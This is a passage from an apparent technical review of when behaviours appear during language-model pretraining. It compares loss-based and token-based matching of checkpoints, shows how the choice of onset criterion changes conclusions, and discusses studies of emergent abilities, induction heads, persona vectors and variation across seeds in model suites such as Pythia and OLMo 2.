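The perplexity of some tokens rose in the 1.3B model after the first tenth of training, but in larger models it rose and then fell again. Someone who had studied only the 1.3B model would have concluded that training makes these predictions worse. Xia and colleagues checked the tokens' parts of speech and positions but could not find out what the tokens have in common.

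When the researchers plotted these trajectories against perplexity on held-out text, the curves of different sizes largely overlapped. The one clear exception was on the tokens that the 1.3B model had got worse at predicting, where its curve kept rising while those of the larger models turned down together. This is partly to be expected, because the researchers chose those tokens using the 1.3B model's own record, so chance rises in that record made a token more likely to be chosen.

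Models with the same perplexity also had almost the same average accuracy, whatever their size, on 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tests. Accuracy on individual tasks fluctuated much more, but it also tended to be similar across sizes at the same perplexity.

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same English and Chinese corpus for 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens. They tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens on 12 English and Chinese benchmarks. On each benchmark, the scores from all three sizes fell on a single curve when plotted against training loss.

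A second experiment makes their case much stronger. They trained 28 smaller models, of 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on between 33 and 500 billion tokens. Each model completed a learning-rate schedule planned for the length of its run. The results again fell largely on shared curves, so the pattern isn't limited to mid-run checkpoints. Intermediate checkpoints from these runs showed the same trend with more scatter.

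On four of the benchmarks, all three of the larger models scored at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then they improved. These were MMLU (exam questions in English), C-Eval (exam questions in Chinese), and English and Chinese versions of the arithmetic test GSM8K. Some researchers had argued that such sudden starts come from all-or-nothing scoring, which gives a model no credit for raising the probability of the right answer until that answer is the most likely one. Du and colleagues therefore also measured the probability of the correct choice on MMLU and C-Eval, and the threshold remained.

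The threshold has less support than the shared curve. The 28 smaller models all stayed near chance on these four tests, so only three runs show where performance begins to rise. The 2.2 threshold also doesn't apply to other suites, because the value of a loss depends on the corpus and on how the tokenizer divides text. Du and colleagues still found that results for Pythia and Meta's LLaMA models supported their general conclusion, except that early in its training, LLaMA-65B did worse than smaller LLaMA models at the same loss. They had read these values from published plots and suspected that smoothing had distorted the early points, but they had no checkpoints to test this.

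Later tests have mostly upheld the shared curve when the training data stay fixed. Lourie and colleagues assume that it holds across changes in size, settings, architecture and even tokenizer, as long as the pretraining data are the same, and they credit Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025) with showing this. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compared several ways of stretching a limited supply of text. Runs from every strategy and size fell on one curve when ability was plotted against validation loss. But one of the paper's two measures of ability is a kind of loss, the number of bits a model needs to encode the correct answer, and the other is an average over five benchmarks. Both measures are more likely to produce a smooth curve than a score on a single task.

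At equal tokens, a small model can also appear slow just because the shared training recipe suits it badly. Matching by loss corrects for this to the extent that poor tuning only delays learning and doesn't change what the model learns. Lourie and colleagues trained small models with randomly chosen settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss at that size, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

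### The case for a shared order

Other researchers compare the order in which models acquire behaviours, without requiring a shared measure of training progress. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen tested 1,418 combinations of model, seed and checkpoint. The models included Pythia from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, the Stanford GPT-2 models, and 18 new models of three architectures, two of which (Mamba and RWKV) are not transformers.

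The researchers tried to predict each model's probability for a word from three simple quantities: the word's frequency, its 5-gram probability (how often it follows the preceding four words in a large corpus), and its similarity in meaning to the context. They fit a separate linear regression on these quantities at every checkpoint.

All the models went through the same phases. Their predictions first came to track word frequency. Then the influence of frequency fell while that of 5-gram probability rose, and finally both levelled off. At the end, small models still depended more on frequency and less on 5-grams than large models did, as if they had stopped earlier in the same sequence.

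At the peak of the frequency phase, when a model has learned little beyond which words are common, the study's three quantities explain 86 to 98% of the variation in word probabilities, depending on the model. The fit then drops, most of all in the largest Pythia models, but stays at or above 50%. The regression probably misses much of what makes large, mature models useful.

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied more recognizable skills. They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as copying a string, forming a plural, translating a word or naming a country's capital. Another 38 tasks combined such operations, such as translating a word into French and writing it in capital letters. They tested ten models with public checkpoints: four Pythia models from 410M to 12B, three OLMo 2 models from 1B to 13B, OLMo 3 7B, Amber and Crystal.

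The researchers counted a skill as acquired at the first checkpoint where the model answered more than 80% of that skill's questions correctly. Every model learned copying and simple pronoun questions early, followed by changes of case, then word forms, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge. The models learned multi-step problems late or never. For each pair of models, the researchers calculated the rank correlation between the orders in which the two acquired the skills, which is 1 if the orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. It ranged from 0.64 to 0.93 across the 45 pairs, with a mean of 0.81.

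These are high values for models with such different training data, but two details make them less convincing. Skills that a model never acquired all tied for last place in its ranking, so two models that both fail the hardest tasks automatically agree about them. This agreement shows which tasks are hard, but not when models learn them. Also, in 22 of 76 cases, a combined skill appeared before at least one of its components, although it appeared before both in only three.

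Size also seems to affect the order. OLMo 2 1B has a correlation of 0.92 with Pythia-1.4B, which a different laboratory trained on a different corpus. Its correlation is 0.80 with OLMo 2 7B and 0.72 with OLMo 2 13B. The small OLMo 2 model therefore agrees more with a small model from another family than with larger models from its own. Shared failures on hard tasks could explain some of this.

The agreement also depends on a fixed standard of success. When Liu and colleagues instead counted a skill as learned once a model reached 80% of its own best score, the mean correlation fell to 0.50. They suggest that a weak model can get close to its own low best score long before it can really do the task. The loss account predicts the same pattern. If accuracy depends on loss, models should reach a fixed accuracy at similar losses, but a given fraction of their own best scores at different losses.

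### Whether the two cases conflict

If small and large models learn skills in the same order, that is consistent with using loss to measure their stage of training. Within a run, loss mostly falls as the token count rises, so ordering skills by the tokens or by the loss at which they appear gives nearly the same list. A rank correlation doesn't measure timing, so two models could have a correlation of 1 even if one needed a hundred times as many tokens to learn the same skills.

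If each skill depended only on loss, as the loss account holds, all models trained on the same corpus would acquire the skills in exactly the same order. Liu and colleagues found less agreement than that, with correlations from 0.72 to 0.91 among the four Pythia sizes. Noise could explain the difference, since some tasks have only 5 or 10 questions and the tested checkpoints are roughly 20 billion tokens apart. The two lowest correlations both involve Pythia-2.8B, whose mislabelled checkpoints could make some skills appear too early, but the highest correlation also involves it. Comparing two runs of the same size with different seeds would show how much noise lowers the correlation, but the ten models include no such pair.

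The loss account does conflict with the claim that an effect needs a certain number of tokens whatever the size of the model. A larger model normally has a lower loss after the same number of tokens, so an effect can't generally appear at the same token count and the same loss in all sizes. The results of Michaelov, Levy and Bergen give little support to a common token count. In Pythia, larger models generally entered the phases earlier. The order was reversed in the two GPT-2 sizes, which is a problem for the loss account too, unless the larger GPT-2 also had the higher loss early on. The models trained on OpenWebText, a corpus of web pages, generally entered the phases in fewer steps than Pythia, with only a quarter as many tokens per step.

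Early in training, though, it can be hard to tell whether an effect depends on the number of tokens read or on the loss. All the models are then limited mainly by how little text they have read, so their losses differ less. By the loss formula, Pythia-12B reaches the 6.9B's step-1,000 loss at about step 900, which falls between Pythia's checkpoints. The gap is far larger at the end of training, when the 12B reaches the 6.9B's final loss at about step 79,000. For models far apart in size, the two measures differ clearly even early on. The 12B reaches the 160M's step-1,000 loss at about step 260. These figures are rough, especially during warmup, but they show why an effect that arises in the first few billion tokens can seem to follow either measure. Claims that circuits form at similar token counts across sizes need to be checked with this in mind.

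To distinguish between measures of training stage, researchers need effects that appear late in training, or models far apart in size. Biderman and colleagues report a possible example in the Pythia models. After step 65,000, models with at least 2.8 billion parameters began to answer questions more accurately when the relevant terms were more common in the training text. Earlier checkpoints did not show this correlation, and smaller models largely lacked it even at the end of training.

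The loss account explains half of this result. By the formula, the 1.4B model never quite reaches the loss that the 2.8B has at step 65,000, so it should lack the effect. But the 12B reaches that loss at about step 19,000, so it should show the effect long before the 2.8B does. If closely spaced checkpoints confirmed that the 2.8B and 12B both start to show the effect near step 65,000, that would be evidence that when the effect appears depends on the number of training tokens, or on something else tied to the step, such as the learning rate, rather than on loss.

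A more direct test would keep model size and text fixed and vary the loss at a given token count. A researcher could train one architecture twice on the same batches, once with a well-chosen learning rate and once with a poor one, and compare when an effect appears. If it appeared at the same token count in both runs, that would support using tokens to measure the stage of training. If it appeared at the same loss instead, that would support using loss. If neither matched, the learning rate would probably be affecting the mechanism in a way that total loss does not capture.

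### What equal loss can hide

Loss is an average over all the tokens in a text, and any particular ability is irrelevant to most of them. Suppose one token in a thousand requires some skill, and one model's loss on those tokens is higher than another's by 2. The weaker model then gives the right token about a seventh as much probability, yet its overall loss is only 0.002 higher. Few studies match checkpoints' losses that closely. The definition of loss therefore doesn't guarantee the shared curves, which are an empirical finding about how these models learn.

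Matching models by loss can fail when their training data differ. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) compared two series of models with the same basic architecture but very different training data. It measured loss per character so that tokenizer differences would not affect the comparison, and still found that models with the same validation loss could perform differently on tasks. Matching by loss is therefore much safer within Pythia than between Pythia and OLMo.

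Two models trained on the same data can have equal loss and still differ. Xia and colleagues looked for text that small models find more likely than large ones do. Larger models assigned higher probability even to ordinary text with random words added and to false answers to test questions. The researchers then generated text by subtracting the 30B model's probabilities from the 125M model's at every word. The result was grammatical but strange, such as a cheerful opening that led to bad news. On this text, models of different sizes had different perplexities even when their perplexities on ordinary text matched. Because the researchers built the text to bring out a difference, it is weak evidence of how common such differences are. But models of other sizes followed the same trend, as did the GPT-Neo models, so the difference isn't specific to the two models used to generate the text.

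Differences can also appear only after further training. Du and colleagues cite earlier work in which models with equal pretraining loss performed differently after fine-tuning on a task. Their own results are for models that were prompted but not fine-tuned, so the two findings are compatible. Researchers comparing how small and large models respond to fine-tuning still can't assume that matching the models' pretraining loss makes the comparison fair.

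It also matters which text the loss is measured on. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) trained toy transformers of four sizes to continue interleaved sequences of numbers. The larger models lowered their error earlier, but they also overfitted more, getting better on sequences from the training collection while getting worse on new ones. Two of these models could therefore have the same error on one kind of sequence but not on the other. Ordinary language models overfit far less in a single pass through their text. But OPT's 300 billion training tokens include only 180 billion distinct ones, and the deduplicated Pythia models also repeat part of their corpus, so measuring loss on held-out text is safer.

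To study one mechanism, it helps to match checkpoints on overall loss and then compare their loss on only the tokens that the mechanism should affect. For induction heads, those are tokens that complete a pattern from earlier in the text. If the small model does much worse on these tokens at the same overall loss, it must do better on others. A missing induction head in the small model would then not just be a sign that it is at an earlier stage of training.

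## When an effect appears

A matching rule makes two models comparable, but to claim that an effect appears earlier in one of them, a researcher must also define when an effect appears. Most measurements rise over many checkpoints, so the researcher has to pick a point on the curve. This point, called the onset, is the first moment in training, or the smallest model size, at which the measured effect passes a stated criterion.

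### Three ways to date one curve

Three kinds of criterion are common:

- a fixed threshold: the score first passes a set value, such as 50% accuracy;
- a share of the final value: the score first passes, say, half of what the same model reaches at the end of training;
- a change point: the curve bends from flat to rising, which researchers often locate by fitting a few straight segments and taking the first joint.

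Suppose a small model's accuracy on a task stays at zero until step 2,000, then rises by 10 percentage points every 1,000 steps until step 6,000. After that, it rises by only 1 point every 1,000 steps, reaching 60% at step 26,000, when training ends. The change point is at step 2,000. The model reaches half its final score at step 5,000, but doesn't reach 50% accuracy until step 16,000. These three points in training differ by up to a factor of eight, even though the curve has no noise.

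In the same example, a larger model starts to improve at step 3,000, gains 20 points every 1,000 steps until step 6,000, and then also gains 1 point every 1,000 steps, finishing at 80%.

| Criterion | Onset in the small model | Onset in the large model |
|---|---|---|
| Change point | Step 2,000 | Step 3,000 |
| Half of the final value | Step 5,000 | Step 5,000 |
| 50% accuracy | Step 16,000 | Step 5,500 |

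Measured by the change point, the effect appears later in the larger model than in the smaller one. Measured by the share of the final value, it appears at the same time in both, and measured by the fixed threshold, it appears almost three times as fast in the larger model. The claim that "larger models learn this sooner" therefore means little without the criterion.

A change point is the best guide to when a mechanism starts to form. A fixed threshold applies the same standard to every model, which matters more if the question is when a model becomes able to do something. An onset defined as reaching some share of the final value depends on when training stops. If the run had continued and the score had kept rising, the onset would be later, even though early training was the same. This criterion also fails for transient effects, whose final value is close to zero.

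A threshold also has to lie above the score expected by chance, which can vary from model to model. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) measured how much attention each head gives to the token that an induction head should attend to. In a model that sees 4 tokens at a time, a head with random attention gives that token about a quarter of its attention. They simulated random heads and found that a score had to reach 0.72 in such a model to stand out from chance, compared with 0.16 in a model that sees 16 tokens.

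### Onset in size, and onsets that nobody can see

A researcher can find when an effect appears in training by following one model size through its checkpoints, and the size at which it appears by comparing all the models in a suite at the same point in training. That size depends on the point chosen. In OLMo 2, only the 13B and 32B models learn to judge which of two countries is larger, the 32B at about 400 billion tokens and the 13B at about 1 trillion. A researcher comparing the models at 500 billion tokens would therefore place the onset at 32 billion parameters, rather than the 13 billion found by comparing the finished models. Even 13 billion is an upper limit, since the suite has no model between 7B and 13B.

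An effect's onset is censored when the data only set limits on it. The term comes from medical statistics, where a trial may end before some patients relapse. In a model suite, the onset can lie before the first checkpoint, between two checkpoints, or after the last one. The last case is the easiest to misread, because if a small model lacks an effect at its final checkpoint, that checkpoint doesn't show whether the effect is impossible at that size or the run ended too soon.

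Theory occasionally settles whether a small model can ever show an effect. Aoyama and colleagues cite proofs that a transformer needs at least two layers to do the induction task, unless its width grows exponentially. A one-layer model of ordinary width will therefore lack induction heads however long it trains. Most effects have no such proof, so researchers need other evidence. They can train the small model for longer, or look for a slow rise in a more sensitive measure. They can also train a network of the same size on text that makes the effect easier to learn. If that network learns the effect, size alone did not prevent the original model from learning it.

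Censored onsets also distort trends if a researcher plots onset against size and leaves out the models that never showed the effect. The slowest learners are then missing, so size appears to matter less than it does. It is better to record these models' onsets as "later than the end of training" and use a statistical method that handles censored onsets.

### The dispute over sudden onsets

The best-known claims about the model size at which an effect appears concern abilities that seem to appear all at once. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They argued that on some tasks, models below a certain scale score no better than chance while models above it do much better, and that nobody could have predicted the improvement by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.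 If both claims are true, still larger models may have abilities that we can't predict from tests on current ones.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, accepted the scores but blamed the scoring. Their argument runs as follows:

1. As models grow, their average loss per token falls smoothly.
2. The probability p that a model gets a token right therefore rises smoothly.
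3. Many tests give credit only if the whole answer is right. For an answer of k tokens, with independent errors, the chance of that is p^k.
4. For long answers, p^k stays near zero until p is fairly close to 1, and then climbs steeply.
5. The sudden jump therefore comes from the scoring, and a score with partial credit should rise smoothly.

For an answer of ten tokens, the numbers are:

| Probability of each token, p | Average number of correct tokens | Chance that all ten are correct, p¹⁰ |
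|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.60 | 6 | 0.6% |
| 0.70 | 7 | 2.8% |
| 0.80 | 8 | 10.7% |
| 0.90 | 9 | 34.9% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 59.9% |

A model whose per-token accuracy improves from 0.5 to 0.6 gets one more token right per ten-token answer on average, but on a test of 100 questions scored by exact match, it will most likely score zero both times. Improving from 0.8 to 0.95 is not a much bigger step, but it raises the score from about 11% to 60%. To reach 50% exact matches, a model needs a per-token accuracy of 0.5 for one-token answers and about 0.93 for ten-token answers, so improvement can appear at very different points on two tasks that a model learns at the same pace.

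Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo checked the argument on arithmetic with GPT-3 models. Performance jumped when they scored answers by exact matching, but improved gradually when they counted the edits needed to correct each answer. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed for BIG-Bench appeared under just two scores, exact matching and a multiple-choice score that depends only on the top-ranked option.

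The fourth step is arithmetic, and it's a good reason to distrust any sudden onset measured by exact matching alone. The move from the first step to the second is the weak point, because a smooth overall loss can hide an abrupt change in the few tokens that need a particular skill. The two sides disagree about whether p rises smoothly on those tokens, so researchers have to measure it for each task.

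Wei and colleagues had raised the scoring problem in their own paper. They argued that emergence also occurs on classification tasks, where partial credit explains little, and that a jump in correct final answers does not explain why the intermediate steps improve. The thresholds that Du and colleagues found support this view, because they remained when the score was the probability of the correct choice. The steep curve also matters in practice, because a sum with nine of its ten digits right is still wrong for anyone who relies on the answer. The gradual curve is more useful for predicting when the steep rise will come.

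Checkpoints allow a closer test because one training run gives many more points on the curve than a handful of finished models. Aoyama and colleagues tracked four measures of induction through the training of a 125-million-parameter network. Three are graded: how much attention the best head gives to the correct earlier token, how much a head's output raises the logit of the correct next token, and how highly the whole model ranks that token. The fourth, accuracy, counts only the top-ranked token, so it misses a rise from 50,257th place to second. All four changed abruptly at around the same time, with accuracy slightly behind. All-or-nothing scoring delayed the onset but can't have created the abruptness, because the graded measures showed it too.

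The delay can be large enough that the choice of score matters greatly. Aoyama and colleagues fitted an equation for the onset of each measure across 35 models. For the batch and sequence length of that example, the equations give an onset of about 9,000 to 12,000 steps for the graded measures and 48,000 for accuracy. For Pythia's much larger batches, they give roughly 320 to 430 steps for the graded measures and 450 for accuracy, so the choice of score hardly matters there.

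A network can carry information that it doesn't use, so researchers who measure inside it must also choose whether to look for when the information appears or when the network starts to use it. In *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) split the activations (the numbers a network computes at each layer) of seven models into components and searched for small sets that would preserve either the activations themselves or the model's predictions. Preserving the activations typically took 73% of the available components, while preserving the predictions took 6.6% and lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points. The exact shares depend on how heavily the method penalizes each extra component. Still, most of what shapes an activation seems to have little effect on the output at that moment, so some information may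 be readable from a network long before the network starts to use it.

### Induction heads: early at every size

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* reported in 2022 that induction heads form early in training in models of every size with at least two layers. Aoyama and colleagues give that paper's range as 1 to 3 billion tokens, while later work by two of them found 64 million to 2 billion. They suspected that the difference came from how much text a model sees at each training step.

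To test this, they trained 50M, 125M and 350M networks on a billion tokens each, varying the number of sequences per batch (B) and the number of tokens per sequence (C). They also tested six Pythia models from 70M to 6.9B. At each checkpoint, they gave the model 50 random tokens and then the same 50 again. They scored each head by how strongly it attended from a token in the second copy to the token that had followed it in the first. Knowledge of language is useless on random tokens, so a high score has to come from copying. They defined the onset as the first joint in a fit of three straight segments.

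The number of steps before the heads form is well described by

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

Each step uses B × C tokens, so the number of tokens read by then is

N = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

Doubling the batch size makes the heads form after about 23% fewer steps but 55% more tokens. Two suites can therefore differ in the token count at onset purely because of their batch sizes. For Pythia, which uses batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, the formula gives an onset at roughly step 400, or 0.85 billion tokens, at every model size.

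The predicted and observed token counts have a correlation of 0.986, which slightly overstates the formula's accuracy because B and C help determine both counts. In a harder test, predicting the number of steps for models left out of the fit, the formula accounts for 77 to 93% of the variation. That is still very good for a rule that uses no information about the network itself.

Adding model size did not improve the equation. The estimated effect is almost exactly zero, but the 95% confidence interval for a model 100 times larger runs from 0.55 to 1.8 times the original onset time, so small effects of size could have gone undetected. They would be hard to see in Pythia because the predicted onset falls between the checkpoints at steps 256 and 512. Pythia's larger models also use lower learning rates, which might cancel out a real effect of size.

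A large effect is unlikely, though. If induction heads formed at a fixed overall loss, the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, with its corrected values, suggests that they would form about four times earlier in Pythia-6.9B than in Pythia-70M. The formula is rough this early in training, but a fourfold difference is well outside the confidence interval. For induction heads, the number of updates and the text in each update are therefore better measures of training stage than loss.

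Whether the heads form depends on the text. Aoyama and colleagues found no sign of them in models that saw 16 tokens or fewer at a time. They also trained 50M networks on artificial text, controlling how often a token recurred and how often the same token followed it again. When one token in ten was a recurrence, heads formed if the same token followed at least 30% of the time, but not at 10 or 20%. In a separate experiment on natural text, more repetition made the heads stronger but did not make them form sooner. Ordinary text of normal length has plenty of repetition, which helps explain why these heads form so reliably.

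### Term frequency in Pythia: late, and only in larger models

In Pythia, by contrast, term frequency affects accuracy only after step 65,000 (136 billion tokens) and only in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters. To measure this effect, Biderman and colleagues asked models to add or multiply two numbers, and grouped the questions by how often the first number had occurred in the text each checkpoint had seen. They also grouped trivia questions by how many passages in that text mentioned all the relevant names.

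The effect appears only above a certain model size and after a certain amount of training, but low scores might explain much of this. The smaller models rarely gave a right answer, even with up to 16 worked examples in the prompt, and the trivia score counted only exact matches. A model that gets almost everything wrong gets common and rare terms wrong alike, so its accuracy can't depend on frequency. Frequency may therefore already influence the smaller models, and the effect may become visible at 2.8B only because models of that size can answer some of the questions.

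The released checkpoints are enough to check this. A researcher could measure the probability that Pythia-1.4B gives to each correct answer and test whether it rises with frequency before the model starts to get answers right. If it does, the onset at 2.8B comes from how answers are scored. If it doesn't, a real change at that size becomes more plausible.

Once the accuracy gap between common and rare terms appeared, it kept growing during training. Biderman and colleagues measured this on multiplication by comparing accuracy on the most common tenth of numbers with accuracy on the least common tenth.

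### Comparing countries in OLMo 2

A test can also make an ability seem to appear too early if a model can score well without it. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, gave OLMo 2 models prompts such as "By total area, among the two countries France and Brazil, the larger country is". A model can answer by comparing the areas, but it can also name the country it has seen more often, or the one that comes first or last in the prompt. Naming the more frequent country works fairly well because large countries tend to be mentioned more.

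| Training tokens | OLMo 2 1B | OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 13B | OLMo 2 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion | 62% | 67% | 67% | 56% |
| About 100 billion | 52% | 51% | 57% | 61% |
| About 400 billion | 51% | 64% | 62% | 73% |
| About 1 trillion | 46% | 62% | 68% | 80% |
| About 2.5 trillion | 55% | 62% | 74% | 80% |
| End (3.9 to 5 trillion) | 61% | 65% | 74% | 85% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. By accuracy alone, the 13B model is about as good after 9 billion tokens as after a trillion. With a threshold of 65%, the 7B model would pass at its first checkpoint, at about 5 billion tokens. With a threshold of 70%, the 13B model would pass at 504 billion tokens, fall back to 62% at the next checkpoint tested, and stay above the threshold only from 2.5 trillion tokens onwards.

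Chan and colleagues therefore looked at which answers each model chose. At every checkpoint, they fitted a regression that predicts the model's choices from how often each country had appeared in training so far, the order of the two names, and the countries' true areas. They presented every pair in both orders so that a preference for a position would not be mistaken for a preference for a country. They then removed each predictor in turn and measured how much worse the regression became.

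All four models relied on frequency at first and then on position. The true areas had almost no influence on the 1B's and 7B's answers at any point. In the 13B the areas became important at about 1 trillion tokens, and in the 32B at about 400 billion. At its first checkpoint, the 32B relied mainly on frequency in 15 of 18 task versions, which came from nine comparison tasks each posed in both directions. These included 8 of the 9 versions that asked for the smaller item, where the more familiar name is usually wrong.

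Frequency therefore matters almost from the start here, but only after step 65,000 in the Pythia experiment. The results are compatible because the two experiments measure different things. A model can favor names that are common in its training data without having learned any geography, but it can answer common questions more accurately than rare ones only after it has learned some of the answers.

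Chan and colleagues conclude that the 1B and 7B models lack the capacity to learn the comparison from natural text. Their own small-scale experiment shows that this conclusion depends heavily on the training text. They trained networks of 163 million parameters on about a billion tokens of natural text mixed with sentences that state the correct comparison. When those sentences made up 0% or 0.01% of the mix, the networks ended up relying on position. At 0.1%, they began to use the true areas after about 2,500 steps, and at 1% they did so within the first 1,000. Memorizing the pairs can't explain this, because a network trained without a fifth of the pairs did about as well on those as on the rest.

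A network more than 40 times smaller than OLMo 2 7B can thus learn the task. Learning was easier for the smaller network because the added sentences used the exact wording of the test, while in natural text the areas and comparisons are scattered and worded in varied ways. Still, the result suggests that the 7B model failed because its text gave too little help for a model of that size, not because such a network cannot compare countries.

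It is harder to judge whether more text of the same kind would have been enough. The 13B and the 32B learned the task after nearly the same compute, because 13 billion × 1 trillion is close to 32 billion × 400 billion. The 7B had used that much by about 1.9 trillion tokens and trained for another 2 trillion without learning the task, so compute alone does not set the onset. But the loss formula puts the finished 7B just above the loss at which the larger two learned. If the onset depends on reaching that loss, the 7B only needed more text, while the 1B could never reach it on any amount. The 7B's gap is much smaller than the formula's likely error, so this is a hypothesis to test by training the 7B further.

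### When the first checkpoint comes too late

The checkpoints in the early OLMo releases start too late to study when induction heads form. They are 1,000 steps apart, and the first comes after 4 billion tokens. With sequences of 2,048 tokens, the formula of Aoyama and colleagues predicts that the heads start to form near step 320, after about 1.3 billion tokens. Every public checkpoint would then already have them, so the checkpoints couldn't be used to compare the timing between model sizes.

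Chan and colleagues had the same problem with the frequency phase in OLMo 2. They solved it by rerunning the first 1,000 steps of the 1B model's training from random weights, less than a thousandth of the full run. On seven of the nine tasks, frequency was already the strongest influence at step 200, the first point they tested. Readings on the other two tasks were weak and probably noisy.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) shows how a measuring method can hide when an effect first appears, even when checkpoints exist. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a personality trait such as malice or flattery. Adding it to the activations while the model writes makes the trait stronger in the text. The study looked for four of these vectors in 17 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B. The researchers described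 a character called Alex as either cruel or kind, then had the model continue sentences such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet with a lot of cash inside". A second model scored the continuations, and the researchers kept the coherent ones that showed the intended trait. The vector is the average activation on the cruel texts minus the average on the kind ones.

Steering with trait vectors failed at 4.2 and 8.4 billion tokens, where the continuations were incoherent or didn't show the trait. It first worked at 13 billion tokens, or 0.22% of training. Random vectors of the same strength had little effect, so the steering was specific to the trait. The vector for malice reached its full effect almost immediately, while the one for humour was still weak at the end of pretraining.

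The first successful checkpoint gives the latest possible date for the onset, although Moskvoretskii and colleagues describe it as a lower bound. The direction existed by then and may have existed earlier. The two failures do not show that the direction was absent at 8.4 billion tokens, because the method works only on a model that can write coherent text. The study's range of 8.4 to 13 billion tokens therefore dates when the vector can first be extracted.

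Here too, the onset depends on the criterion. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree, from 1 for identical directions to 0 for unrelated ones. The earliest vectors already steer the model, but their similarity to the final ones is only about 0.3. A researcher who required a similarity of, say, 0.8 would put the onset much later than one who required an effect on the text.

In Apertus 8B, the first public checkpoint comes after 210 billion tokens, and vectors for these traits already work there. They could have started working earlier than in OLMo 3, at the same point, or up to 16 times later. Moskvoretskii and colleagues report 0.22% of training for OLMo 3 and 1.4% for Apertus, but the second figure is only the position of the first public checkpoint. Earlier Apertus checkpoints would narrow the range, though only back to the point where the model begins to write coherently.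 To look further back, a researcher could give every checkpoint the same prewritten texts about cruel and kind characters and compare the activations, which wouldn't require the model to write anything.

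## What repeated runs and retraining from a checkpoint add

Most of the onsets described so far come from one training run at each model size. If a 7B model lacks an effect that a 13B model has, the difference may come from size or from the random starting weights and data order of those two runs. Researchers need more runs at each size to tell these causes apart.

### One run per size

Suppose a team trains a small and a large model five times each, changing only the seed, and gives all ten models the same test.

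| Model | Accuracy in each run (%) | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 46, 49, 50, 51, 54 | 50 |
| Large | 48, 52, 53, 55, 57 | 53 |

The large model is better by 3 points on average. A team with one run per size would see only one of the 25 possible pairings. The small model wins in 6 of these pairings, once by 6 points, and the large model wins another by 11. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 4.5 points here, which is larger than the 3-point average difference. With ten runs at each size, the difference between the averages would have a standard deviation of about 1.4 points.

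The margin of error usually reported with a benchmark score reflects only the limited number of questions, not this kind of chance. A longer test would shrink the margin, but the run might still be unusual for a model of its size.

Real models can vary even more. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) tested nine 160M Pythia runs on the IOI task. Every run preferred the wrong name for a period early in training, but the lowest accuracy ranged from 14.7% to 36.3% across runs. The official 160M, 410M and 1B models reached lows of 31.7%, 29.3% and 36.3%, all within the range of the 160M runs, so these three results are no evidence that size affects how far accuracy falls.

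### Ten runs at each of five sizes

The nine runs come from *PolyPythias*, an extension of Pythia. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained models of 14M, 31M, 70M, 160M and 410M parameters nine more times each, with new seeds. Each of the 45 runs has the usual 154 checkpoints, for a total of about 7,000 new checkpoints.

A new seed changes the starting weights, the order of the training data and the sequences themselves, because the training code shuffles documents before it cuts the text into sequences. The model card for EleutherAI's *pythia-160m-seed1* lists six extra 160M runs, three that change only the data order and three that change only the starting weights. Both changes moved Dahiya and Blondin's IOI scores by several points, but three runs of each kind are too few to tell which matters more.

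Average performance was stable across runs. On the four benchmarks where the models beat chance, larger models did better than smaller ones, and most runs of the same size ended with similar accuracy. Accuracy also fell between about steps 10,000 and 100,000 at every size except 410M, with the largest drops in the smallest models. The official 70M and 160M models' late drops in LAMBADA accuracy are therefore unlikely to be accidents of those two runs.

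Individual answers varied much more than averages. The team measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of questions on which two models choose the same option, and p_e is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. If two models choose evenly among four options, they agree by chance on 25% of questions, so a kappa of 0.5 means they agree on 62.5%.

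Van der Wal and colleagues compared each new run with the original run of the same size. Agreement, measured by kappa, peaked near 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there for the rest of training. The team suspects that agreement peaked early because all the runs chose the same wrong default answers, not because the models knew more. This would fit the early phase in which predictions mostly track word frequency, since models that prefer common words will often prefer the same option.

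The final kappa matters more for comparisons across sizes. At a kappa of 0.5, two equally accurate runs choose different answers on more than a third of four-option questions. So if a large model answers a question correctly and a small one doesn't, another run of the small model might have got it right.

The team also tested what the networks represent internally by training probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from a network's activations. The probes covered seven language tasks, such as identifying parts of speech, names and sentiment. The team tracked how well the probes did over training, how compactly the activations encoded the information, and how far the relevant directions turned between checkpoints. Across pairs of model sizes, the trajectories of these measurements had average correlations of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.94, respectively.

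They conclude that small models strongly indicate how representations develop in larger ones. The correlations support this for the shape of the curves between 14M and 410M. But correlations ignore differences in level, and the larger models did encode more information. Some of the agreement comes from the shared training recipe, because how much the directions turn roughly follows the learning rate, which rises and falls at the same steps in every model.

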